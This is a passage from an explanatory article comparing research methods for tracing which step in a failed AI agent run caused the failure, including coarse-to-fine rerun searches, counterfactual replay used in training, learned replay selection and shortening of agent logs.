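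Shen and colleagues use fewer reruns by starting with a coarse search. They rerun the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. Where the success rates at two neighbouring points differ by at least 25 percentage points, they test the midpoint and keep halving the gap until they reach two consecutive steps. They then add reruns on both sides of the largest drop. The search averaged 331 reruns per failure. If each rerun took 100 steps, that would be 33,100 agent steps, about a twelfth of the full scan, although a 200-step run would need more starting points than their shorter runs. If the chance of success declines gradually, by less than 25 points from one starting point to the next, the search doesn't narrow the decline down to a single step.

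Other researchers choose in advance which steps to test. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests at most four steps per run while training a software agent. It favours steps where the model was uncertain and where it changed something, such as a file. At each one, the agent tries a single alternative, and the method credits the original action with the difference between the two final results. Training took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for the standard method. With equal training time, the new method still solved 41.7% of test tasks, while the standard method solved 36.7%.

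Trying one alternative per step is enough for training, but it gives weak evidence about what caused a single failure. The method can also miss important mistakes. If the airline agent was confident when it wrote "refundable", the method would never test that step. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) instead trains a predictor on earlier replays. The predictor estimates how much each decision mattered and how uncertain that estimate is. Both help determine which decisions to replay within a fixed budget.

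Wang and colleagues shorten the log instead. A model proposes a small set of steps, and the software replays only those to see whether the same tests fail. In one run of 103 steps, the first two proposals reproduced only 5 of the 14 failing tests. The third kept 12 steps and reproduced all 14. The method found a shorter version of 79% of the failed runs and reduced the typical run from 129 steps to 8. Some of the remaining steps may be correct actions that the failure depends on, such as creating the file that a later edit broke, so a developer still has to find the mistake among them.
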